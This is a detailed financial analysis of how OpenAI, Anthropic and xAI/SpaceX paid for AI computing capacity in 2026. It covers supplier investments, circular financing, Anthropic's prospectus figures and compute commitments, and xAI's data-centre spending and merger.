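Nvidia's accounts suggest that its investment in OpenAI was in cash. In the six months to July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) spent $42.4 billion in cash on shares in other companies, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It had also promised to invest another $25 billion, which it lists separately from the cloud capacity it has agreed to rent. OpenAI presumably pays for the 5 gigawatts itself, through the companies that host the chips.

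Nvidia does not say how much of the cash went to OpenAI, but its accounts put limits on the amount. New investment added $17.9 billion to its stakes in private companies in the quarter to April 26, and $13.1 billion in the next quarter. Unless Nvidia was also selling large private stakes, it can't have paid OpenAI more than $17.9 billion around the closing. The six-month total of $31 billion covers every private company Nvidia invested in, so it had probably not paid OpenAI the full $30 billion by late July. Three payments of $10 billion on the same dates as SoftBank's would fit these figures, but that is a guess.

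An earlier plan was more openly circular, because OpenAI would have received money for installing its investor's products. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Outlook Business' *Nvidia to Invest $30Bn in OpenAI, Previous $100Bn Partnership Plan Scrapped* reports that Nvidia would have paid $10 billion on signing and the rest as each gigawatt came into service. By February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had told reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). The $30 billion purchase of shares replaced the plan.

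### What OpenAI buys from its investors

| Investor | Shares in this round | OpenAI's purchases from the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50bn | $100bn of cloud services over eight years, on top of an earlier $38bn contract |
| Nvidia | $30bn | 5 gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia systems, price undisclosed |
| SoftBank | $30bn | 20-year leases on about 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio, from its subsidiary SB Energy |
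| Microsoft | undisclosed | $250bn of cloud services, agreed in October 2025 |

Amazon's investment is tied to the collaboration agreement it signed with OpenAI on the same day. GeekWire found that if the two companies ended that agreement, any unpaid part of the $35 billion would lapse. OpenAI also promised to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium chips, which gives Amazon a second large customer for them besides Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told CNBC that the company's forecast of $200 billion in capital spending for 2026 already accounted for the partnership. Some of the hyperscalers' total spending is therefore due to a startup that Amazon was about to finance.

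Microsoft established this pattern. It took part in at least four of OpenAI's earlier rounds, by Deutscher's count, and for years had the first right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion more of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with rival clouds such as Amazon's.

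The Ohio leases involve two of the investors. SB Energy is the landlord, and Nvidia has agreed to cover certain lease and power payments if OpenAI defaults. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders would rely on Nvidia's instead. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fell 5%, and by mid-August it was proposing less than half as much, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. Nvidia capped the signed guarantees at $105 billion. They take effect in stages from Nvidia's 2029 financial year, shrink as OpenAI pays its rent, and end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will use Nvidia's hardware almost exclusively.

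The guarantee is more than three times Nvidia's investment, and no funding total includes it. If OpenAI failed in the 2030s, Nvidia could lose a major customer and the value of its OpenAI shares while also owing SB Energy rent.

OpenAI's cloud contracts are large enough to account for nearly everything it has promised to buy. The Azure and Amazon contracts total $388 billion and Oracle's is worth about $300 billion. The sum of about $688 billion is close to the "more than $665 billion" of chip and data-centre commitments that The Information reported in July. It is slightly higher probably because OpenAI has already used some of the capacity.

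### One dollar round the loop

Suppose Amazon invests one dollar in OpenAI, which spends it on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Suppose AWS pays 65 cents (an invented figure) for the chips, buildings and electricity needed to provide a dollar's worth of capacity.

| Step | Amazon's cash | OpenAI's cash | Entry in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys OpenAI shares | −$1.00 | +$1.00 | an investment, with no effect on Amazon's profit |
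| OpenAI rents capacity from AWS | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | revenue for AWS and a cost for OpenAI |
| AWS pays its suppliers | −$0.65 | 0 | 35 cents of profit for AWS |
| Result | −$0.65 | 0 | |

Suppose Amazon invests a dollar in OpenAI, and OpenAI spends it on Amazon computing that costs Amazon 65 cents to provide. Amazon then has 65 cents less cash, shares that cost a dollar, and 35 cents of reported profit, even though nobody outside the two companies has bought anything from OpenAI. If OpenAI collapses, Amazon writes off the dollar of shares, and the profit it reported will have come from its own investment.

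If users pay $1.50 for the answers and software that OpenAI produces with a dollar of AWS capacity, OpenAI can pay for the next dollar of capacity itself, and Amazon's investment is ordinary vendor finance. If users pay only 50 cents, OpenAI needs another 50 cents from investors to rent the same capacity again. If Amazon provides that too, half of what OpenAI then pays AWS is Amazon's own money.

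OpenAI's revenue covered about 48% of its costs in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported $10 billion of revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion. Comparing revenue with costs this way is a little harsh, because some of the money went on training models that OpenAI had not yet started to sell.

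The money also doesn't return to investors so neatly. The $100 billion contract averages $12.5 billion a year, so it would take four years to pay Amazon an amount equal to its $50 billion investment, and in the meantime OpenAI can spend the money at Oracle or Microsoft. Nvidia's money passes through a cloud company, which keeps some for buildings, electricity and profit before it orders chips.

### When the loop inflates demand

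Even when customers cover only half the cost, the investment may not raise the supplier's total sales. If AWS could have rented the same capacity to someone else, the investment only changes who gets the chips. This was largely true in 2026, when rents for AI chips were rising and Nvidia reported that it could not get enough supply. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales, so chips that cost it 25 cents to make could bring in a dollar's worth of OpenAI shares. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia also gives up the dollar that another customer would have paid.

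Suppliers' investment in OpenAI could still have raised prices, because OpenAI was using that money to bid for scarce capacity. In a slump, it would also raise sales, because suppliers would have idle chips and their investment would pay for orders that nobody else wanted to place. Outsiders would find the change hard to spot because the sales would look the same in the accounts.

The possible size of the effect differs between the two suppliers:

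- Amazon's $12.5 billion a year from the new contract is about 7% of AWS's annualised revenue of $169 billion, as reported by Amazon (2026) for the second quarter.
- Nvidia's $42.4 billion of share purchases equals 24% of its revenue in the same six months, though that includes investments in many companies besides OpenAI.

The 24% is an upper limit, reached only if every dollar came straight back as chip orders. But that maximum amount equals almost half of Nvidia's revenue growth over those months, which was $87 billion compared with a year earlier. Shareholders who value Nvidia for its growth therefore have more reason to worry than those who look only at its total sales.

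Critics have mostly questioned demand. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group, asked "Is this demand real?" in Fortune (2025) as investors reassessed a series of such deals. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* notes that some analysts call Nvidia's deals circular financing, while others call them vertical integration because Nvidia gains influence over how companies pay for, install and connect its chips.

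Defenders argue that the investments are good in their own right. When Amazon announced the deal, it quoted Jassy as saying he expects OpenAI to be "one of the very big winners". If Amazon's stake has risen in line with OpenAI's valuation, the shares it bought for $50 billion were worth over $70 billion on paper by November. Nvidia argues that AI developers have plenty of demand but can't get long-term contracts and cheap loans, and that its guarantees fill the gap.

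Nvidia's argument fits the evidence on demand for computing capacity, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's customers will eventually pay for what OpenAI rents. The paper gain doesn't show this either, because OpenAI's valuation partly reflects the money its suppliers put in. Both sides would probably agree to judge the question by whether OpenAI's revenue catches up with its costs before its suppliers stop investing. Huang said in March that the $30 billion "may be the last time" Nvidia invested in OpenAI, because OpenAI was preparing to go public.

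### The rounds before and after

OpenAI's rounds in 2025 and in the autumn of 2026 relied less on its chip and cloud suppliers.

| Round | Headline sum | Valuation | Received by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | up to $40bn | $300bn post-money | $41bn by December 2025 |
| October 2025, sale of existing shares | none | about $500bn | nothing |
| February–March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn post-money | $70bn confirmed, at most $122bn |
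| Autumn 2026 | $30bn sought, then $20bn | $1.25 trillion | $11–15bn |

SoftBank led the March 2025 round. TechInformed reports that it paid $7.5 billion in April and $22.5 billion on December 26, while other investors put in $11 billion. CB Insights had dated the $22.5 billion to late October, two months before OpenAI received it. SoftBank sold its Nvidia shares that autumn, and its finance chief said that investing in OpenAI required it to sell existing assets (Fortune, 2025). By February 2026 it had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), and the new $30 billion would almost double that. Reuters' *SoftBank Completes $40 Billion Bet on OpenAI* describes the October 2025 sale of OpenAI shares as a secondary sale. It set a new price but raised no money for OpenAI, because the buyers paid existing shareholders.

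At the start of the autumn 2026 round, investors offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation. It then lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and the target to about $20 billion, as AI shares fell and some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

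Investors wired $11 billion to OpenAI on November 6. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) gives the same amount. A few days later, CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). But in December, Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026) still put it at about $11 billion and reported that OpenAI had extended the round.

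Dina expected the largest backers to come from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, alongside American investment firms such as Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. This round was also linked to computing capacity, because OpenAI would get an option to lease data-centre space in the region.

The two 2026 rounds give some idea of how much OpenAI can raise without its big suppliers. Investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put $12 billion into the first, and the second had raised $11–15 billion by early December. The test is imperfect because the second round came at a much higher price and in a falling market, but both sums are small compared with the $80 billion that Amazon and Nvidia promised in February.

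### How far the money goes

OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its revenue was about $2 billion a month in March, according to heise, and had reached an annual rate of $50 billion, or $4.2 billion a month, by the end of September, according to Deutscher. If revenue stayed at that level through December, OpenAI would take in roughly $35 billion in 2026, enough to cover about 70% of its compute spending if it had no other costs.

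With salaries and everything else included, customers paid for a little under half of OpenAI's costs in the third quarter. The company had to find the rest, about $11 billion, from money it had raised. At that pace:

- The $122 billion would last almost three years, once OpenAI had received all of it.
- The $11 billion from November would last about one quarter.
- OpenAI's $4.7 billion credit line, which it had not used when the round closed, would last less than six weeks.

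These figures are rough because an operating loss is not the same as cash spent, and "adjusted" results usually leave out some costs, such as pay in shares. They also assume that the loss stays the same, though OpenAI plans to grow quickly. Epoch AI cites an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, and uses 12 gigawatts as an example. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when its capacity averaged roughly 1.25 gigawatts, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 12 gigawatts would cost over $150 billion a year, which is more than the whole $122 billion round and about three times OpenAI's annualized revenue in September.

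## Anthropic: funding rounds, revenue and compute contracts in its share prospectus

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. Its revenue covered about 97% of its costs in the third quarter of that year, even though it spent heavily on extra computing capacity at short notice. OpenAI's revenue covered a little under half of its costs in the same quarter. Anthropic raised about $213 billion from investors over the year and seems to be holding most of it in reserve. It has promised to pay for roughly $900 billion of compute and infrastructure by 2045.

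### Shares sold in 2026

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, most of which is a prospectus describing its business and finances. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26, with accounts up to June. Anthropic amended it on November 2 to add third-quarter accounts, and again on November 10.

The sale closed on November 20. Anthropic sold about 1.1 billion shares at $83 each and received $91.6 billion before bankers' fees (Anthropic, 2026). Early shareholders sold another 24 million shares and kept the proceeds. The price was above Anthropic's expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, although US share indexes were at seven-month lows, according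 to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). That gain went to the buyers, and Anthropic would have received about $15 billion more if it had sold at $97.

On the same day, seven strategic investors bought $26 billion of shares at the same price of $83 each: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and an arm of TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and others. Nearly all of them sell Anthropic computing capacity or make components used to provide it.

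| 2026 | Sale | Raised by Anthropic | From strategic investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | funding round | $30bn | no published split |
| May | funding round at $965bn post-money | $65bn | $15bn |
| November | public share sale | $91.6bn | none identified |
| November | private sale alongside it | $26.0bn | $26.0bn |
| Total | | $212.6bn | at least $41bn |

The May round included $15 billion that hyperscalers had committed earlier. This matches the shares that Google and Amazon agreed to buy in March and April, about $10 billion for Google and about $5 billion for Amazon, so the round probably brought in $50 billion of new money.

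Strategic investors therefore supplied at least 19% of what Anthropic raised in 2026. Microsoft and Nvidia had together promised up to $15 billion in November 2025. If all of it went into the February round, the strategic share would be 26%. By comparison, Amazon and Nvidia alone promised 66% of OpenAI's $122 billion. Anthropic's suppliers also have little say in how it is run, because most strategic partners hold non-voting shares and one special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

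### What Google and Amazon have promised and paid

Google and Amazon have financed Anthropic since 2023. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms of the agreements they signed in March and April 2026.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for shares under the 2026 agreement | about $10.0bn | about $5.0bn |
| Further money promised | up to $20bn, until December 2030 | up to $15bn |
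| Main conditions | revenue targets and terms in other compute contracts | capacity milestones, each releasing $5bn |
| Cap on ownership | 14.99% | 12% |
| Anthropic's minimum cloud spending | $121.3bn | $110.0bn |

The two companies together promised up to $50 billion under these agreements, of which they had paid $15 billion. The full $50 billion would be 22% of the $231 billion that Anthropic has to spend on their clouds. Anthropic had drawn none of Google's further $20 billion by the end of June. That $20 billion falls by up to $10 billion if Google used its right to buy shares alongside the public sale. Google bought shares in November, but Anthropic has not said how many.

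Google's money would be the least dependable in a slump, because Google can defer the payments linked to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic says it has exceeded every target so far. Amazon's instalments depend on how much capacity Anthropic has under its contracts with Amazon, so they should arrive at about the same time as the bills for that capacity.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. These should have turned into shares, but conversion would have taken Amazon's stake above 12%. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found a $15.7 billion gap between their valuations of such notes.

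### Revenue and the cost of compute

Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The table also gives quarterly figures for 2026. Its figures come from Zinner and three articles on the filing: Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The figures for early 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from the growth rates and half-year totals.

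| | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about $1.2bn | about $2.3bn | about 200% | |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7bn | about $3.4bn | about 71% | −$1.7bn |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 48% | +$1.0bn |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58% | −$0.6bn |

Compute's share of revenue fell so quickly because Anthropic had fixed the price of much of its capacity in advance, and revenue then grew faster than the compute bill. The share rose again in the third quarter, when Anthropic needed more capacity than it had booked and spent $5.0 billion, half of its compute bill, on short-term contracts. Anthropic says these cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones. If the short-term price was one and a half times the long-term price (a ratio assumed for illustration), the same capacity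 under long contracts would have cost about $3.3 billion, and compute would have taken 48% of revenue, as it did in the second quarter.

Most of the compute goes to work other than serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15% of revenue, and the cost of research computing at $9.7 billion. Together these would be 74% of revenue, which doesn't match the 55%, so the $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs.

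Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but hardly any of that was cash. Some of its investors held notes that convert into shares, and as the share price rose, so did the value of what Anthropic owed them. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, which the operating results in the table exclude.

Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic "spent very little money", because it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. The $131 billion is right, since Sean counts $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments, a total of $131.9 billion. The $141 billion is harder to check but plausible. Anthropic's large rounds from 2025 to May 2026 total $108 billion, which leaves $33 billion for smaller and earlier rounds, convertible loans, and any money from Microsoft and Nvidia not included in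 the large rounds.

If both figures are right, Anthropic has used up only about $9 billion of investors' money, net, since it was founded. Its compute has cost much more. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and the first nine months of 2026 add about $19 billion. Even if all $9 billion had gone on compute, customers would have paid for roughly two-thirds of that $26 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue covered 96% of all Anthropic's operating costs, including salaries. So revenue has paid for most of Anthropic's compute so far, and most of the money from the funding rounds is still in the bank, which gives suppliers confidence that Anthropic can honour its long contracts.

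Anthropic's cash, investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit came to $146.7 billion before the November sale. Sean calculates that this was 2.1 times the $69.8 billion of commitments then due over the next 12 months. The November proceeds raise the total to about $264 billion, or 3.7 times the slightly larger 12-month commitments in the last amendment.

### Why the totals for its commitments differ

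The October filing left the total of Anthropic's compute contracts blank, so journalists and analysts each added up the contracts they could find. Anthropic then reported a total of $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10. The second figure is the best total for everything Anthropic has signed, but it mixes minimums, maximums and leases.

- Mowshowitz's "roughly $800b" is a rounded estimate from the October filing, before Anthropic published a total.
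- Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud contracts, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. The $475 billion includes $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which adds three minimums to a SpaceX figure that is a maximum. "At least" is therefore too strong.
- Forlini's $542–567 billion adds $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027 to an estimate of $125–150 billion for Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its table of commitments. Forlini describes the $417 billion as one deal signed on December 31, 2025, but Anthropic signed its main contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX in 2026, so the date is probably just the end of an accounting period.
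- The $441 billion counts only contracts that Anthropic can't cancel. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) marks $441.7 billion that way in its own tracker, and another $218 billion as partly cancellable.

By AIStockWire's count, about half of the $900.9 billion is therefore firmly binding and about a quarter is partly binding. The remaining $241 billion is either missing from the tracker or listed without clear terms. The tracker is an aggregator's reading of the filings, so its split is less reliable than the individual contract terms below.

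| Supplier | Amount | Period | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon, cloud | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Microsoft, cloud | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | minimum, but Anthropic can drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
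| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | into 2029 | either side can cancel from early 2027, with notice |
| Google-designed chips from several providers | $125–150bn (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | depends on delivery and price, outside the total |
| Data-centre partners | $125.2bn, excluding interest | five years | leases |

Anthropic's firmest commitments are to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and total $276.2 billion. It can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. The minimum payments average about $34 billion a year, according to Sean. The cloud companies still have to build the capacity before they can collect the money, and some of Microsoft's is behind schedule.

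Anthropic's commitments are also growing quickly. Its minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later. Some commitments are hard to find. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the prospectus does not name Akamai, an internet infrastructure company whose own filings disclose about $11.6 billion of business from Anthropic.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports when the bills fall due:

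| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449bn | $30bn |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $71 billion of commitments for the next 12 months. It will need much more by 2028. If compute took 55% of revenue, as in the first half of 2026, bills of $117 billion a year would require about $213 billion of revenue, three times the third-quarter pace.

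### Leased chips and data centres

Anthropic has been moving from renting cloud capacity towards arranging its own, under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the capacity from them. It expects Direct to supply a growing share of its compute and to bring "long-term economic advantages". The $125.2 billion of rent averages $25 billion a year, not far below the combined minimums for the three clouds.

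Forlini reports another motive. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's shareholders and customers, but they also compete with it. Anthropic warns in the filing that they could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from its orders. Software that moves work between four families of chips (Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia's and AMD's) already gives Anthropic some independence from any one supplier.

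Anthropic's largest purchases of chips for this purpose are of Google's TPUs. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, it announced a plan to use up to a million of them, worth tens of billions of dollars and drawing over a gigawatt in 2026. A million seventh-generation TPUs would have almost twice the computing power that Anthropic used from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. In April 2026 it added an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of newer TPUs, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

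Outside investors own at least some of these chips. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a special purpose vehicle that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for data centres reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were finding lenders for about $36 billion of debt. By July the vehicle had bought chips with about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The lenders therefore depend first on Anthropic's rent and, if it stops, on the chips' resale value and Broadcom's guarantee.

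Broadcom also lends to Anthropic, though not in cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes a contract that lets an Anthropic subsidiary pay the quarterly rent on chips it leases from Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes, which are written promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of certain terms, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and left the debt for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.90 billion at 13%.

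The notes let Anthropic use chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, but it pays well above what a safe borrower would. Broadcom helps design the chips, supplies them, leases some to Anthropic, accepts notes as payment for the rent, guarantees other lenders' debt, and has owned Anthropic shares since November. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose money on all of these arrangements at once.

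### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Kahn argues that Anthropic's bills are fixed for years while its income is not. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, equal to 4% of the minimum payments Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic expects its growth to slow and warns that it may have to cut prices. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would move some of the risk onto them.

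Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the criticism at a conference in December 2025, before the filing. He said the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue that capacity will bring. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it can't pay. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecast, a level it expects to beat about nine times in ten. This account fits the third quarter, when Anthropic ran short of capacity and had to pay extra for it. But the commitments have become much larger since he spoke, so the third quarter is weak evidence of whether the newer ones are equally cautious.

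The other reply is that margins improve as customers fill the capacity that Anthropic has already paid for. The fall from 200% to 55% of revenue is strong evidence that this can happen, and so far customers have increased their use very fast, with those from a year earlier spending about nine times as much by September 2026. But if revenue falls short, the fixed bill takes a larger share of it. The next table applies different growth rates to third-quarter revenue and compares the results with the $70.7 billion due by September 2027.

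| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Commitments due, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68bn | 104% |
| 10% | $87bn | 82% |
| 27% | $128bn | 55% |
| 47%, as in the third quarter | $195bn | 36% |

To keep compute at 55% of revenue, Anthropic therefore needs to increase revenue by about 27% a quarter, a little over half its latest growth rate. The table is only a rough guide, because fast growth would require more capacity than Anthropic has booked, raising the share above the 36% in the last row. With no growth, Anthropic could save money by ending the SpaceX contracts.

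Anthropic has so much cash that it could survive a long stall in revenue growth. In one such scenario, revenue would stay at $17 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, and costs other than compute would stay at about $5.7 billion a quarter, their third-quarter level excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

- Revenue over those four and a quarter years would be about $288 billion.
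- Compute and infrastructure commitments would take $452 billion.
- Other costs would take about $96 billion.
- The shortfall would be about $260 billion, against roughly $264 billion of cash, investments, November proceeds and unused credit.

Anthropic could then just about pay its bills to the end of 2030, but it would have almost nothing left for the $449 billion due afterwards. It would run out earlier if it also had to pay for the $125–150 billion of Google-designed chips. If revenue fell by a third and stayed there, the gap would grow by $96 billion. Either suppliers and lenders would have to accept less than Anthropic had promised them, or shareholders would have to put in more money. In that case, Google could defer much of the money it has promised.

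Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. The November sale supports that conclusion, because Anthropic raised $117.6 billion in a weak market while OpenAI was struggling to fill a $20 billion round. But investors bought shares after Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and they may be less generous if it has to raise money again after a year of slow growth.

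## xAI and SpaceX: a startup that bought its own chips

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to develop the Grok models. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it bought most of its chips itself. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and agreed in May to rent some of its computing capacity to Anthropic. By the third quarter, Anthropic's rent made up about two-thirds of the AI business's revenue.

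### How xAI paid for its data centres

xAI opened its first large cluster, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It started with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and doubled that number within months. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Colossus 1 now holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips of several generations. xAI then built the larger Colossus 2 nearby. By May 2026 the company had 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in operation, according to The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter that analysed SpaceX's prospectus.

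The money came mostly from selling shares:

| Date | Announced sum | Form |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $6bn | shares |
| December 2024 | $6bn | shares |
| July 2025 | $10bn | half shares, half debt |
| January 2026 | $20bn | shares, some bought by Nvidia and Cisco |

xAI owned most of its chips but also rented some. In January 2026 a fund run by Valor Equity Partners, an early investor in xAI, bought $5.4 billion of computing equipment and leased it to an xAI subsidiary. Apollo led $3.5 billion of the financing, and Nvidia invested in the fund, which bought Nvidia's chips.

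xAI announced $22 billion in funding before 2026, only slightly more than the $18.8 billion its AI business spent on data centres and equipment from 2023 to 2025. SpaceX's accounts now include xAI's earlier results, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What’s Really Coming Next* (2026) gives AI capital spending of $0.5 billion in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025. xAI also had to pay for salaries, electricity and other running costs, so it needed the January round to keep building.

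Estimates of the data centres' cost per megawatt differ by a factor of ten. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* cites an early draft of the prospectus that put the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, and calculates that Anthropic's rent would repay the investment in under a month. The $2.7 million can't include the chips. At that price, Colossus 1, which supplies about 300 megawatts, would cost $810 million, or about $3,700 for each of its 220,000 chips, while a single H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Dividing all AI capital spending up to March 2026, $26.5 billion, by the 1 gigawatt in operation gives about $27 million per megawatt. That is a little too high if some of the equipment was not yet running, but much closer to the full cost.

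### The merger and the share listing

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion, according to Cyborg's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp*. SpaceX paid in its own shares, so the merger itself gave xAI no cash, but it let the AI business draw on the profits of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and raise money in the name of a much larger company. SpaceX justified the deal differently in its *S-1* (2026), arguing that its rockets and satellite manufacturing could put AI computing into orbit cheaply. Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer tested the price.

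SpaceX listed its shares in June. It offered 555.6 million shares at an expected $135 each, or $75 billion, and gave the banks an option to buy another 83.3 million, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The $85.7 billion it raised is consistent with selling all these shares at that price, less fees. The listing was the largest on record, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). Musk kept about 82% of the votes.

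In the same month, SpaceX sold bonds for the first time, raising $25 billion and bringing its total from shareholders and lenders to about $111 billion. Both groups soon had paper losses. By early August the shares had fallen by roughly half from their June peak, according to Fortune (2026). The venture investor Tunguz found that bonds due in 2031 were trading at about 98 cents on the dollar and those due in 2056 at about 90 cents. Long-dated bonds lose more value when interest rates rise, so the gap only partly reflects investors' view of SpaceX.

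### What the AI business costs and who covers it

SpaceX's AI business, now called Super Intelligence, includes the social network X, which xAI bought in March 2025. The business's revenue therefore includes advertising and subscriptions as well as Grok and rent. The 2026 figures come from Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026), EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) and Tunguz.

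| | AI revenue | AI capital spending | All SpaceX capital spending | AI operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2bn | $12.7bn | $20.7bn | −$6.4bn |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8bn | $7.7bn | $10.1bn | −$2.5bn |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.6bn | $15.8bn | $18.4bn | loss |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.6bn | $16.4bn | $19.6bn | first profit |

SpaceX spent $40 billion on AI data centres and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice what the business had spent in the previous three years. That is close to the $42 billion that xAI announced across all its large funding rounds as an independent company.

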